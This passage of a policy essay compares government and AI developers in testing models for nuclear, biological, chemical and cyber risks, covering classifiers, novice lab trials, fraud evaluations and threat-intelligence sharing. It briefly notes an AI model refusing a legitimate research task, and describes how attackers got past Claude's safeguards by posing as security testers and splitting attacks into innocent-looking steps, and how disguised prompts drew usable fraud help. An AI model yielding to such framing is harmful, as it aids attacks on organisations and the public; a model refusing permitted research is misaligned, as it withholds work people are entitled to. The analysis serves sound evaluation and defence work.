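Zhang and Henderson take the risk seriously but reach a conclusion similar to Phillips's. They suggest that if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps worry less about restricting information and more about what people could do with it. The sceptics are probably right that models add little for small groups with no access to nuclear material. A filter that costs little to run may still be worthwhile, given how bad a mistake would be.

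### What secrecy costs

The NNSA presumably has a view on how much Claude could help a weapons programme, but outsiders can't check it. Axios reported that Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings because the testing was so sensitive. Outsiders can't infer much about the findings from the classifier, because the NNSA might have wanted one either after an alarming result or as a precaution.

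Outside researchers can't repeat the classifier test either, because they don't have the indicators or the prompts. They have to trust the two organisations that made it, and both have reasons to present the project as a success. Anthropic began offering Claude to American intelligence agencies a week before it announced the nuclear testing. Wendin Smith, an associate administrator at the NNSA, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for this type of evaluation. That is very likely true, but it also means few people are qualified to say when the agency is wrong.

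Some of the secrecy is unnecessary. Anthropic could, without revealing any indicators, publish how many benign prompts it used, how it chose them and how often the classifier raises false alarms in real use. Where tests have to stay secret, one weapons laboratory could repeat another's to give officials with clearances a second opinion.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the industry body also releases material from this work only after careful expert review, because publication could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. One of its aims is to design nuclear security tests that use no classified information. Independent researchers could check such tests, but the tests would probably reveal little about a model's knowledge of weapons design, where the most important answers are secret.

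### Have other developers followed?

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt it. There is little public sign that they have. The forum's page on its nuclear work links to news coverage of the classifier but does not mention any other member using it. In January 2026 the forum was still unsure which industry was best placed to add new safeguards.

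Other developers may find this approach harder to adopt than Anthropic suggested. Any competent developer can build a classifier, but the indicators came from a year of the NNSA's work on Claude. A company that wanted its own list of indicators, or wanted someone to check its classifier's labels, would need the agency's time.

OpenAI has the closest comparable relationship with the weapons laboratories. Its models run at Los Alamos on a supercomputer called Venado, which the laboratory planned to move to a classified network and share with researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* confirms that the models can now run on a classified system. The laboratories use them mainly for research, such as designing new materials. OpenAI's earlier safety work with Los Alamos dealt with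 biological weapons, but when it announced the wider partnership, it said it expected safety work on nuclear risks to follow. The classified system would be a good place to do that work because weapons scientists are on site.

It would also be a tempting target. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that close ties between AI companies and the laboratories give foreign hackers more ways in. It adds that if hackers targeted a company's model in such a setting, officials might mistake the intrusion for an attempt to spy on nuclear systems and respond much more forcefully.

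Other tests may have taken place in secret. The US testing centre's 2026 agreements with developers allow for classified testing, but the only detailed public example is still the one with Anthropic. A 2026 order required federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

The NNSA can test open-weight models without a partner, but it would have few ways to act on a bad result. A classifier on a developer's servers can't protect a model that people run on their own computers, and a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Zhang and Henderson think that weights containing retrievable nuclear secrets might count as Restricted Data, and they want the government to tell developers, before release, where the threshold lies.

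## Biological and chemical evaluations

The law that keeps developers out of nuclear weapons testing does not cover biology. Scientists publish most of what they learn about viruses and bacteria, and a company can hire virologists to write test questions about it. Thurnherr and colleagues note that developers do not need a security clearance to test whether a model gives good advice on laboratory methods or can work out why an experiment failed.

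Biological weapons also don't depend on a scarce material like plutonium. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out that biological threats start from natural substances and common laboratory equipment. The main obstacle for an untrained person is usually a lack of practical skill. Advice from a model might therefore matter more in biology than in nuclear weapons design, but testers can measure practical skill with harmless experiments.

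Governments still know some things that developers don't. Britain and the United States both once had biological weapons programmes, and their intelligence agencies study what other states and terrorist groups have tried. Officials may know at which step an earlier attempt failed, and that can change what a test result means. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and every group known to have tried it failed at the eighth. A model that helps with the other nine would score 90% on a test that weights all ten steps equally, but it wouldn't help with the hardest step. A model that helps only with the eighth would score 10% and could be far more dangerous. A developer who didn't know the history might hold back the first model and release the second.

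### What government adds to each kind of test

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a biology question set and a chemistry question set, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on tasks such as designing experiments and interpreting the output of scientific software. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook them in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry later that year, and by December 2025 the best biology score was about 60% higher than the experts'. A company could have done nearly all of this by paying scientists to write hard questions and keeping the questions private. Experts with security clearances become useful when the questions need to focus on the steps that matter in a real weapons programme.

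Other tests are closer to laboratory work. A model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, or diagnoses an experiment that has gone wrong. UK AISI first saw models write accurate protocols in late 2024, and later laboratory work showed that the protocols were feasible. The best models did up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting. The models were worse at designing plasmids, rings of DNA that biologists use to put new genes into cells. They could find the right sequences online but had trouble joining them in the right order. These tests depend more on good biologists than on secret information, although the institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks.

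Governments have a clearer advantage in laboratory studies of dangerous agents. They own high-containment laboratories and can authorise staff to handle pathogens and nerve agents that a software company could not sensibly keep. These laboratories are unsuitable for trials with beginners, for which Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that stay harmless even when participants make mistakes. Experienced scientists could better use the laboratories to check whether a model's instructions work on the real agent, and so whether the harmless task was a fair substitute. Some universities also have such laboratories. A government would have to make sure that producing a dangerous agent to test a chatbot didn't look like a weapons programme.

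### Trials with novices

A private group ran the largest public trial of whether models help novices with this kind of laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them had internet access, and a randomly chosen half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no instruction in the methods.

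Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without. With so few successes, the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. There were some signs of a benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and among people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 with models succeeded at growing cells, against 40 of 64 without. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The study tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much late-2026 models can help a beginner.

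The best-documented government trial is much smaller. In 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would work with OpenAI to study how GPT-4o, a model with vision and voice features, helped experts carry out a safe experiment. Early volunteers found the video and voice features distracting, and the model kept telling them to press a nonexistent red button on the equipment. Romero-Severson and colleagues then switched to text conversations with a later OpenAI model, o1, and recruited ten laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work. Each had to get *E. coli* bacteria to make a precursor of insulin.

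Three of the five participants with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, as did one of the five with only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four participants with ChatGPT and three without had finished, but chemical analysis confirmed the insulin precursor for only three and two of them, respectively. Staff had also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the work a pilot and say it was too small for statistical conclusions. They think such trials take too long to repeat for every new model, so they suggest running a few large ones to learn where models help, then using the results to build cheaper tests.

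The private trial is a much better study than the other. It had fifteen times as many participants and a plan registered in advance. Hong and colleagues also ran the models without their safety classifiers, a kind of access often associated with government testers. In the other study, Los Alamos contributed scientists, equipment and its own research money, while OpenAI supplied the model and some technical help. No part of that published experiment required a security clearance.

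UK AISI has more striking results, but it has published less about them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, and that novices with AI had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. These findings can be consistent with the private trial, because someone with a workable plan may still fail in the lab. But without the full methods, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the tasks, the models or the help participants received.

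### The American arrangements

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department divides AI testing between the two departments. Energy, which includes the NNSA and the national laboratories, leads all nuclear and radiological evaluations, classified or not. Commerce's testing institute, now CAISI, leads the unclassified evaluations in biology and chemistry. Energy also performs evaluations in these fields, including the classified ones, and can share classified conclusions with Commerce staff who have the right clearances and a need to know.

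A presidential national security memorandum later in 2024 made a similar distinction. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, it told the department to lead testing for nuclear threats through the NNSA, but only to coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats across the government. American officials evidently did not think the weapons laboratories should have the same authority over biology as over nuclear weapons.

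The agreement with Commerce lets Energy offer classified computing systems and the laboratories' scientists, but Commerce negotiates with the developers for access to models. The agreement isn't legally binding and moves no money between the departments. Either department can leave with 30 days' notice, and the agreement lapses in 2029 unless they renew it.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has urged CAISI and the national laboratories to continue evaluating chemical and biological risks with classified datasets. There seems to be no detailed public account of such a test, so outsiders can assess only the plan.

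### The British team

In Britain, the specialists work more closely with the model testers. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reported that when UK AISI took its new name in 2025, it gained the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, as its defence partner. The new name was meant to emphasise risks that include chemical and biological weapons.

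The AI Security Institute's chem-bio team includes virologists, bacteriologists, machine learning researchers and people who study how participants behave in trials. A 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, illustrates what the government can offer them: early access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power and close contact with the security services. The team would draw on published results and, where appropriate, outside laboratories for experiments.

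Because the job gives access to secrets, a successful applicant must pass two levels of vetting. The higher level typically requires about ten years of residence in the UK, which excludes many foreign scientists. The job pays up to £145,000, which is generous for the civil service but modest for an experienced AI researcher.

It is hard to tell what Dstl has added. The AI Security Institute lists Dstl as a partner in its research agenda but omits the details of the institute's work on dual-use science (research that can serve both medicine and weapons). Defence scientists would presumably be most useful in that work.

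### Two studies of biological AI tools

On 26 October 2026 the AI Security Institute published two studies of ways to prevent the misuse of specialised biological models. These models design proteins or other molecules, or predict how they behave, and are usually much smaller than a frontier chatbot.

Some developers of biological tools keep their code private. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection this gives by asking four coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, to rebuild three published tools. UK AISI ran the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The agents received the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. They had no internet access, and each attempt could use one graphics processor for 12 hours. Each agent made three attempts per tool with the abstract and three with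 the full text, for a total of 72 attempts.

The researchers scored each copy as a percentage of the original tool's score on one chosen measure:

| Tool | Result | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-source tool for designing molecules | All four agents roughly matched it, averaging 99% to 102% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which finds a protein sequence to fit a given shape | Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% with the full paper and 101% with the abstract; the other agents averaged 68% to 92% | $19.22 |
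| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | No convincing copy; GPT-5.6 Sol scored well by looking up known structures | $31.24 |

A score above 100% does not mean that an agent built a better tool, because the agent could concentrate on the one measure being scored. For the closed-source tool, that measure was whether the molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything in a living body. Agents may also have drawn on memory, since an automated check found signs of prior knowledge in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, though in only 3 of the 24 at the closed-source tool. The failures on RFdiffusion3 are not very reassuring, because the tool's own published training code scored zero under the same time limit.

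The results support the limited conclusion that withholding code does not reliably prevent someone with the training data from rebuilding part of a tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried to include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. Even a government institute with early access to frontier models had to leave this one out, presumably because the institute had no version without the refusals.

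Other developers remove dangerous material from a tool's training data before publishing its weights. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from UK AISI, Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere, tested this approach in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text, on data with and without viral proteins. The models came in five sizes, with up to 3 billion parameters.

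Filtering worked at first, making the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins while leaving their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was larger in larger models. When the largest model predicted how mutations change a protein, filtering lowered the average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements by 0.124 across 31 viral datasets. Most of that drop came from a single family, the retroviruses, and the family that includes influenza showed almost no change. An average can therefore overstate how protective a filter is for a particular virus.

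Further training on the missing proteins undid the protection, restoring the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model. That figure excludes the work of finding the data, though most of the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used a single model design and measured scientific ability, not the ability to cause harm. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data may be necessary.

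### Which questions needed a government?

Researchers outside government were already working on both problems. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a language model's training data. The model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third. A study by Scale AI, universities and non-profits showed that people may be able to recover harmful knowledge from filtered biological models. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warned in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological tools.

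UK AISI's studies added useful measurements, particularly of how the resources needed to undo a filter increase with the size of the model. The government contributed staff time and a public supercomputer, Isambard-AI. Neither study relied on secret information, and a well-funded university could have done them. The institute may still have a comparative advantage over frontier developers in this kind of work, because a developer would have to take researchers off its own models to find out whether someone else's safeguard fails.

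| Question | Best public evidence | Does it need a government? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model know more biology than experts? | UK AISI's question sets | No |
| Does it help novices finish laboratory work? | The trial by Hong and colleagues | No |
| Do private code and filtered data protect biological tools? | UK AISI's October 2026 studies, alongside private work | No |
| Does success with a harmless substitute predict success with the real agent? | Little or none | Usually, because few others may handle the agent |
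| Does a model help with the step that defeated an earlier weapons attempt? | None | Yes, where the history is secret |

Public evidence is scarcest on the questions where government work is most needed. Officials may have answered these questions in secret, or nobody may have answered them. Until a government publishes at least a general account of this work, the strongest argument that it has an advantage over AI developers in biology rests more on its potential than on demonstrated results.

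### Getting secret results to the people who can fix the model

A developer can't fix a fault if nobody is allowed to tell it what the fault is. The agreement between the Departments of Energy and Commerce provides for briefing cleared officials on classified conclusions, but it doesn't commit either department to telling the developer about them. CSET accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal how an agency obtained it. An engineer who learns only that a model failed a biological test would have to guess which of its answers caused the problem.

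The NNSA's list of indicators avoided this problem in the nuclear case. The same approach is harder in biology because dangerous work looks much like ordinary work. The novices in the private trial grew cells, copied DNA and produced a harmless virus, all of which medical researchers do routinely. If officials tell a company to block help with some technique and can't say why, the company may refuse to help vaccine researchers or decide that acting on the warning isn't worth the trouble.

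Unclassified results reach engineers much more easily than classified ones. UK AISI has got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It reports these weaknesses to the developers, who can try the same prompts themselves. The institute also compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain malicious requests, one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other's. The comparison shows how much safeguards can differ in a short time, though the institute can't take all the credit for the difference.

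The objection is therefore strongest against tests that are entirely secret. A government could instead use its secrets to choose what to test and then run the test openly. In the ten-step example, officials who knew about the eighth step could ask for a trial of a harmless task that requires the same skill, without explaining why they chose it. The engineers would get full transcripts and could see exactly where the model helped. The choice of task might reveal something secret, so officials would need to hide the task among several others, which would make the trial more expensive.

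Some secret findings would be useful even if no engineer ever learned of them. If an open-weight model turned out to help with the eighth step, nobody could withdraw the model, but the security services would know which skills and purchases to watch for.

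## Intelligence on hostile states and criminals

Threat intelligence is knowledge of who hostile actors are, what they want, and what they can and do try. A capability test measures what a model can do regardless of who uses it, so its results can differ a lot from the actual threat. A model may be able to break into a hospital's network even if nobody who attacks hospitals uses it, and a gang may make a lot of money with a model that scores badly on every test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers have put a lot of effort into hacking abilities that never became practical threats. They want risk assessments to also cover how attackers operate and how much damage they could do.

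Governments seem to have an obvious comparative advantage in gathering intelligence on hostile states and criminals. Their spies and police already follow these groups for other reasons, so asking a few more questions about AI takes little extra work. To follow a foreign intelligence service around the world, a developer would have to build an organisation that the law probably wouldn't allow. Yet some of the most detailed public accounts of AI-assisted attacks come from a developer.

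### How knowledge of attackers changes the tests

The AI Security Institute begins its cyber work by looking for ways that AI could cause serious harm, together with the National Cyber Security Centre and other government experts. It then works out which abilities a model would need and writes tests for them. It does the same for crime with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), the police and national security officials. It plans to break down each crime and find the parts where help from a model would make a large difference.

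Intelligence on how attackers use AI can change what a safety test measures. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Russian-speaking hackers whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware. If so, the agents rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. A test in which a model only has to write one piece of malware would miss this ability. A tester who knew about the case could measure how quickly a model gets a detected program past the same defences.

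The other case is a Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the group's activity with a standard catalogue of hacking methods and found that it used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of much less dangerous users. The group was unusual because it had Claude carry out one technique after another with little human help. Testing the techniques one at a time would therefore understate the danger. In both cases, the useful intelligence came from a company's own records.

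### What each party can see

A developer can see users' prompts, the model's replies, and the accounts and payments behind them. When a model works as an agent, the developer may also see the commands it runs on a victim's computer. Once an attacker stops using the service, the developer can no longer see what they do.

A government can intercept communications, recruit informants, seize computers and take reports from victims. These sources can expose attackers who use any AI service, or none. But the information is fragmentary and often arrives long after the crime, and officials usually need legal authority to collect it. Companies also detect a good deal of crime. To choose which frauds to study, the AI Security Institute used figures from Lloyds Bank and Cifas, a fraud prevention body, as well as the City of London Police.

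Suppose an attacker uses two companies' models and one open-weight model to rob a business:

| What the attacker does | What Company A sees | What Company B sees | What the government sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Company A's model, with an access key stolen from a shop, to write a program that finds poorly protected computers | The prompts and code, under the shop's name | Nothing | Perhaps the shop's report of the theft |
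| Uses Company B's chatbot to write emails from a fake recruiter | Nothing | Harmless-looking emails and the attacker's own payment card | Nothing, unless it obtains the company's records |
| Runs an open-weight model at home to sort the stolen files | Nothing | Nothing | The files and prompts, if police seize the computer |
| Demands a ransom and moves the money | Nothing | Nothing | The victim's report, the payment trail and perhaps an informant's account |

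Company A can see that something is wrong, but its records point to the shop. Company B has the attacker's card but no reason to be suspicious. The stolen key is realistic, since Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, had used a key taken from one victim for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The two companies could combine their records without an intelligence agency. *After Mythos*, a policy memo by Rosen and Covino, proposes an exchange in which the main model and cloud companies would work together to detect AI agents that hack. Cloud companies would be useful because they might notice an attacker running an open-weight model on a rented server. If the attacker runs it at home, probably only a government has much chance of finding out. More attackers may do this as open-weight models improve.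 In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Hostile states' own AI programmes are even harder for developers to observe, because a government that trains its own model does not need an account with an American company. Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to track rival states' computing power, models, researchers and plans for using AI. They also want it to develop warning signs that a rival is approaching a dangerous capability. No developer could do most of this legally. But Rosen and Covino are asking ODNI to set up a dedicated team, so they evidently think existing efforts fall short.

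### What Anthropic found

The best-known case is a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful.

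The hackers got round Claude's training by telling it that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate. In a typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, then a person took two to ten minutes to review the work and approve the next step. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities.

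Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Anthropic could not see any work the hackers did without Claude, so the true share may be lower. It also thinks the group passed its access to other teams, whose later activity probably does not appear in Anthropic's records. An intelligence agency that was already watching the group might have known about this activity.

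The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The Russian-speaking hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine, European defence or military drones. To reach some of their targets, they broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and tried to infect guests' devices. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

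Anthropic linked these hackers to a known Russian espionage group partly from their language, methods and targets, and noted that public reporting also supported the link. Microsoft had described the hotel attacks two months earlier. Private companies can therefore learn a lot about attacks outside their own AI services, at least when the victims use the companies' software.

Guru and colleagues studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the rating is Anthropic's own. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may not represent everyone the company banned. Only 54 of the 832 used Claude to move from one computer to another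 inside a victim's network. The rest may have done this with other tools or never got that far, and Anthropic can't tell which from its records.

These reports from Anthropic are strong evidence against the idea that governments are simply better at threat intelligence. The company found a foreign espionage campaign in its own data and could read the attackers' instructions, which an agency intercepting their traffic might never have obtained. But Anthropic has reasons to publish cases that make it look vigilant, outsiders can't inspect the logs, and the company can't count the attackers it failed to notice.

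Governments may still be better at working out who is responsible for an attack. Anthropic's account of the Chinese campaign names a state sponsor but does not explain how the company reached that conclusion. Technical skill, a traditional clue, is also becoming less useful. CyberScoop summarised the September findings as the end of the skill advantage that separated state hackers from lone criminals. Its examples included a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools for exploiting software flaws. If a student can now run an operation that looks like the work of a spy agency, investigators have to rely more on informants, intercepts and money trails.

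### The British work on crime

Experts in serious crime and national security advise the UK AI Security Institute's criminal misuse team, and experts also play criminals in tests, according to AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* To learn what people really ask models, the team has built software to analyse anonymised usage data that is already public. It also hopes to study criminal prompts with the police and with developers, whom it needs because they hold the prompts.

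Its most detailed public result is a study of three frauds: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to get an employee to send money. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) divides each fraud into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims. Law enforcement and policy experts helped choose the scenarios, checked that they were realistic and helped write the grading scale. The researchers then gave 14 models a fixed series of 12 prompts. Some versions stated the criminal purpose openly and others disguised it, for example as research for a security presentation.

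The study ran each of 20,088 differently configured prompts five times. Of these prompts, 88.5% produced a refusal or only generic information, and 5.6% produced something a criminal could use immediately or something even more useful. Disguising a request's criminal purpose raised the average score for usable help by 0.86 points on a six-point scale, while adding a general-purpose jailbreak to the model's instructions made almost no difference. Disguise worked best for identity theft, where the models refused nearly every openly criminal request but often answered the disguised ones.

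Two of the 14 were "uncensored" models, whose safeguards someone had removed by further training. Mai and colleagues ran six of the models at several settings and the other eight, including both uncensored ones, at a single setting, which makes about 30 combinations. The uncensored models therefore produced only 6% to 7% of the answers. They gave ready-to-use help 22.5% of the time, which amounts to about a quarter of all the ready-to-use answers. The other ready-to-use answers came from models that still had their normal safeguards, most of which their developers could improve. The study's own figures therefore don't support the statement in AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* that the most harmful answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weak or missing safeguards.

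The study's comparison with the internet is also weaker than it looks, because Mai and colleagues relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find, without running the searches. The study covers only text, although much reported AI fraud uses fake images and video. Its newest models date from 2025.

Police input made the prompts more realistic, but it may also have tied them to older methods. The British study asked models for advice and written material at each stage of a romance scam. That is quite different from getting an AI agent to build a fake dating app, and Anthropic's September 2026 report includes a network of such apps built to defraud users. Police know most about crimes that victims have already reported, so a test based on their experience needs frequent updates from whoever can see what criminals are trying now.

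The police may also be unable to use the information they have. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* takes its title from the main finding of research based on four months of consultation and interviews with officials, companies and police in the UK and Europe. A developer may send a good lead to a police force where nobody has the skills to follow it up.

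### Why each side holds back

CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, observed in March that AI companies lack an understanding of classified threat intelligence, while government lacks the companies' technical expertise. Each side has difficulty sharing what it knows with the other.

A government's main worry is exposing its sources. If an agency tells a developer that a group is using its model, and the developer bans the group the next morning, the group may work out that somebody is reading its messages. Security clearances solve only part of the problem. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) expects clearances for company staff to remain slow to obtain and limited to American citizens, though the industry employs many foreigners. Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, suggests clearing a small core of experts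 and giving everyone else less secret versions of the same reports.

Companies worry about their users and the law. Most people whose conversations look suspicious have done nothing wrong, and customers may leave a service that passes their chats to the government. Hersman proposes that companies share suspicious patterns, dangerous prompts and model outputs, but no logs that identify users. This would protect privacy but deprive investigators of some evidence. In the example above, Company B's most useful evidence is the attacker's payment card, which an anonymous report would leave out. The company could report the pattern first and hand over the name only if the police got a court order.

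The legal risks vary in how serious they are:

- **Export controls.** A developer whose model produces weapons-related information could face civil or criminal penalties for passing it on. Hersman thinks this makes silence the safer choice.
- **Antitrust law.** Rivals that pool information can look like a cartel. This seems the easiest problem to solve, because American authorities issued a policy statement in 2014 that well-designed sharing can avoid it.
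- **Liability.** The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives legal protection to companies that share information about cyber threats. CNAS (2026) noted that the Trump administration's approach relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation this law enables. By mid-November 2026 it was close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

Companies may also fear that the government will use what they share against them. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over what the company called a narrow way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. A developer that finds a similar weakness may hesitate to tell anyone. Hersman proposes barring officials from using shared threat data for regulatory penalties or prosecutions. That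 would encourage companies to report, but it could also leave officials unable to act on a dangerous model they know about.

### Channels for sharing

The US already has a voluntary channel for sharing information about AI security. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, published a playbook for its partnership with industry and foreign governments. The playbook describes procedures for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses (CISA, 2025). In an accompanying fact sheet, CISA (2025) asks partners to share information about malicious activity and trends before an incident forces them to.

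A more ambitious plan is an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Similar centres already let companies in one industry warn each other about attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, which the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office would set up. Progress was slow, and in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and could not say when it would end, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

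IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the current centres can do the job without a new one. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it may well be right about ordinary cyberattacks, since the same banks and software companies would need the warnings. A new or existing centre could help Companies A and B combine their records, but it would do little to get secret intelligence to them, because these centres handle unclassified cyber threats.

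The US government has meanwhile started other groups. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported in July on one that would bring AI developers and essential services together to share information about software flaws. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had no visible role in it, which is strange because the agency already runs the voluntary channel. On 12 November an AI task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

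Hersman proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" to handle the secret material, with secure computers, cleared staff from both government and companies, and a shared governing board. It would begin with biological threats, for which no established channel exists, and would also run classified tests of models. The same people could learn what an adversary was attempting and check whether a model would help. Rosen and Covino would instead make ODNI the central point for information about AI risks, working with CAISI. Their plan could probably start sooner because it uses existing organisations, but companies would have no share in running the hub and so less assurance about what happens to their information.

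### Agencies that also attack

Some of the agencies that would receive this information break into computers themselves. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, which also does both. An agency that learns of a flaw can tell the company responsible, which protects everyone who uses the product, or keep it secret and use it against an adversary. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which used a hacking tool reportedly leaked from the NSA, disrupted British hospitals.

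Agencies face the same temptation with AI models. Suppose an agency discovers a wording that gets past a model's safeguards and knows that a foreign ministry uses the model. It might not want the developer to find out. It might also want a hostile group's account to stay open so that it could keep reading the group's prompts. Anthropic, by contrast, banned the Chinese hackers' accounts as it identified them. Banning an account protects future victims but can cut off valuable intelligence.

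The conflict is much sharper over flaws than over warnings about attackers. An agency that can protect its source gains little by hiding from a developer that a criminal gang is sending fake job offers. The objection is therefore a reason to be careful about which agency learns of a developer's unfixed weaknesses, but not a reason to oppose sharing threat intelligence in general. Rosen and Covino want the NSA to help AI companies detect threats to their models and data centres. The agency has the right skills, but it would also learn where those companies are vulnerable.

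Hersman would keep the fusion centre separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement, but bring in expertise from the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency. The separation can't be complete, because without those agencies the centre would have few secrets to share. Written rules could require the centre to report flaws to developers by a fixed deadline, and make officials justify any exception to someone outside the agency that wants to keep the flaw secret. Developers still couldn't check what an agency had held back, but they could see how much useful information they got in return for their own reports. If they got very little, they would have less reason to keep sending them.

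## Comparing models from different developers

Officials need comparisons of models from different developers to judge whether a criminal group becomes more dangerous when it switches to a new model. They also need them to estimate how long hospitals and banks have before a dangerous ability reaches models that anyone can download. Developers publish comparisons alongside most of their releases, but they are badly placed to make them.

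### Why developers are poor judges of their rivals

Any developer can open an account with a rival and test its public models, but it can test unreleased models or versions with weakened safeguards only if the rival agrees. Refusals can hide a model's capabilities, so a developer that compares an unfiltered version of its own model with a rival's public version will tend to find its own more capable.

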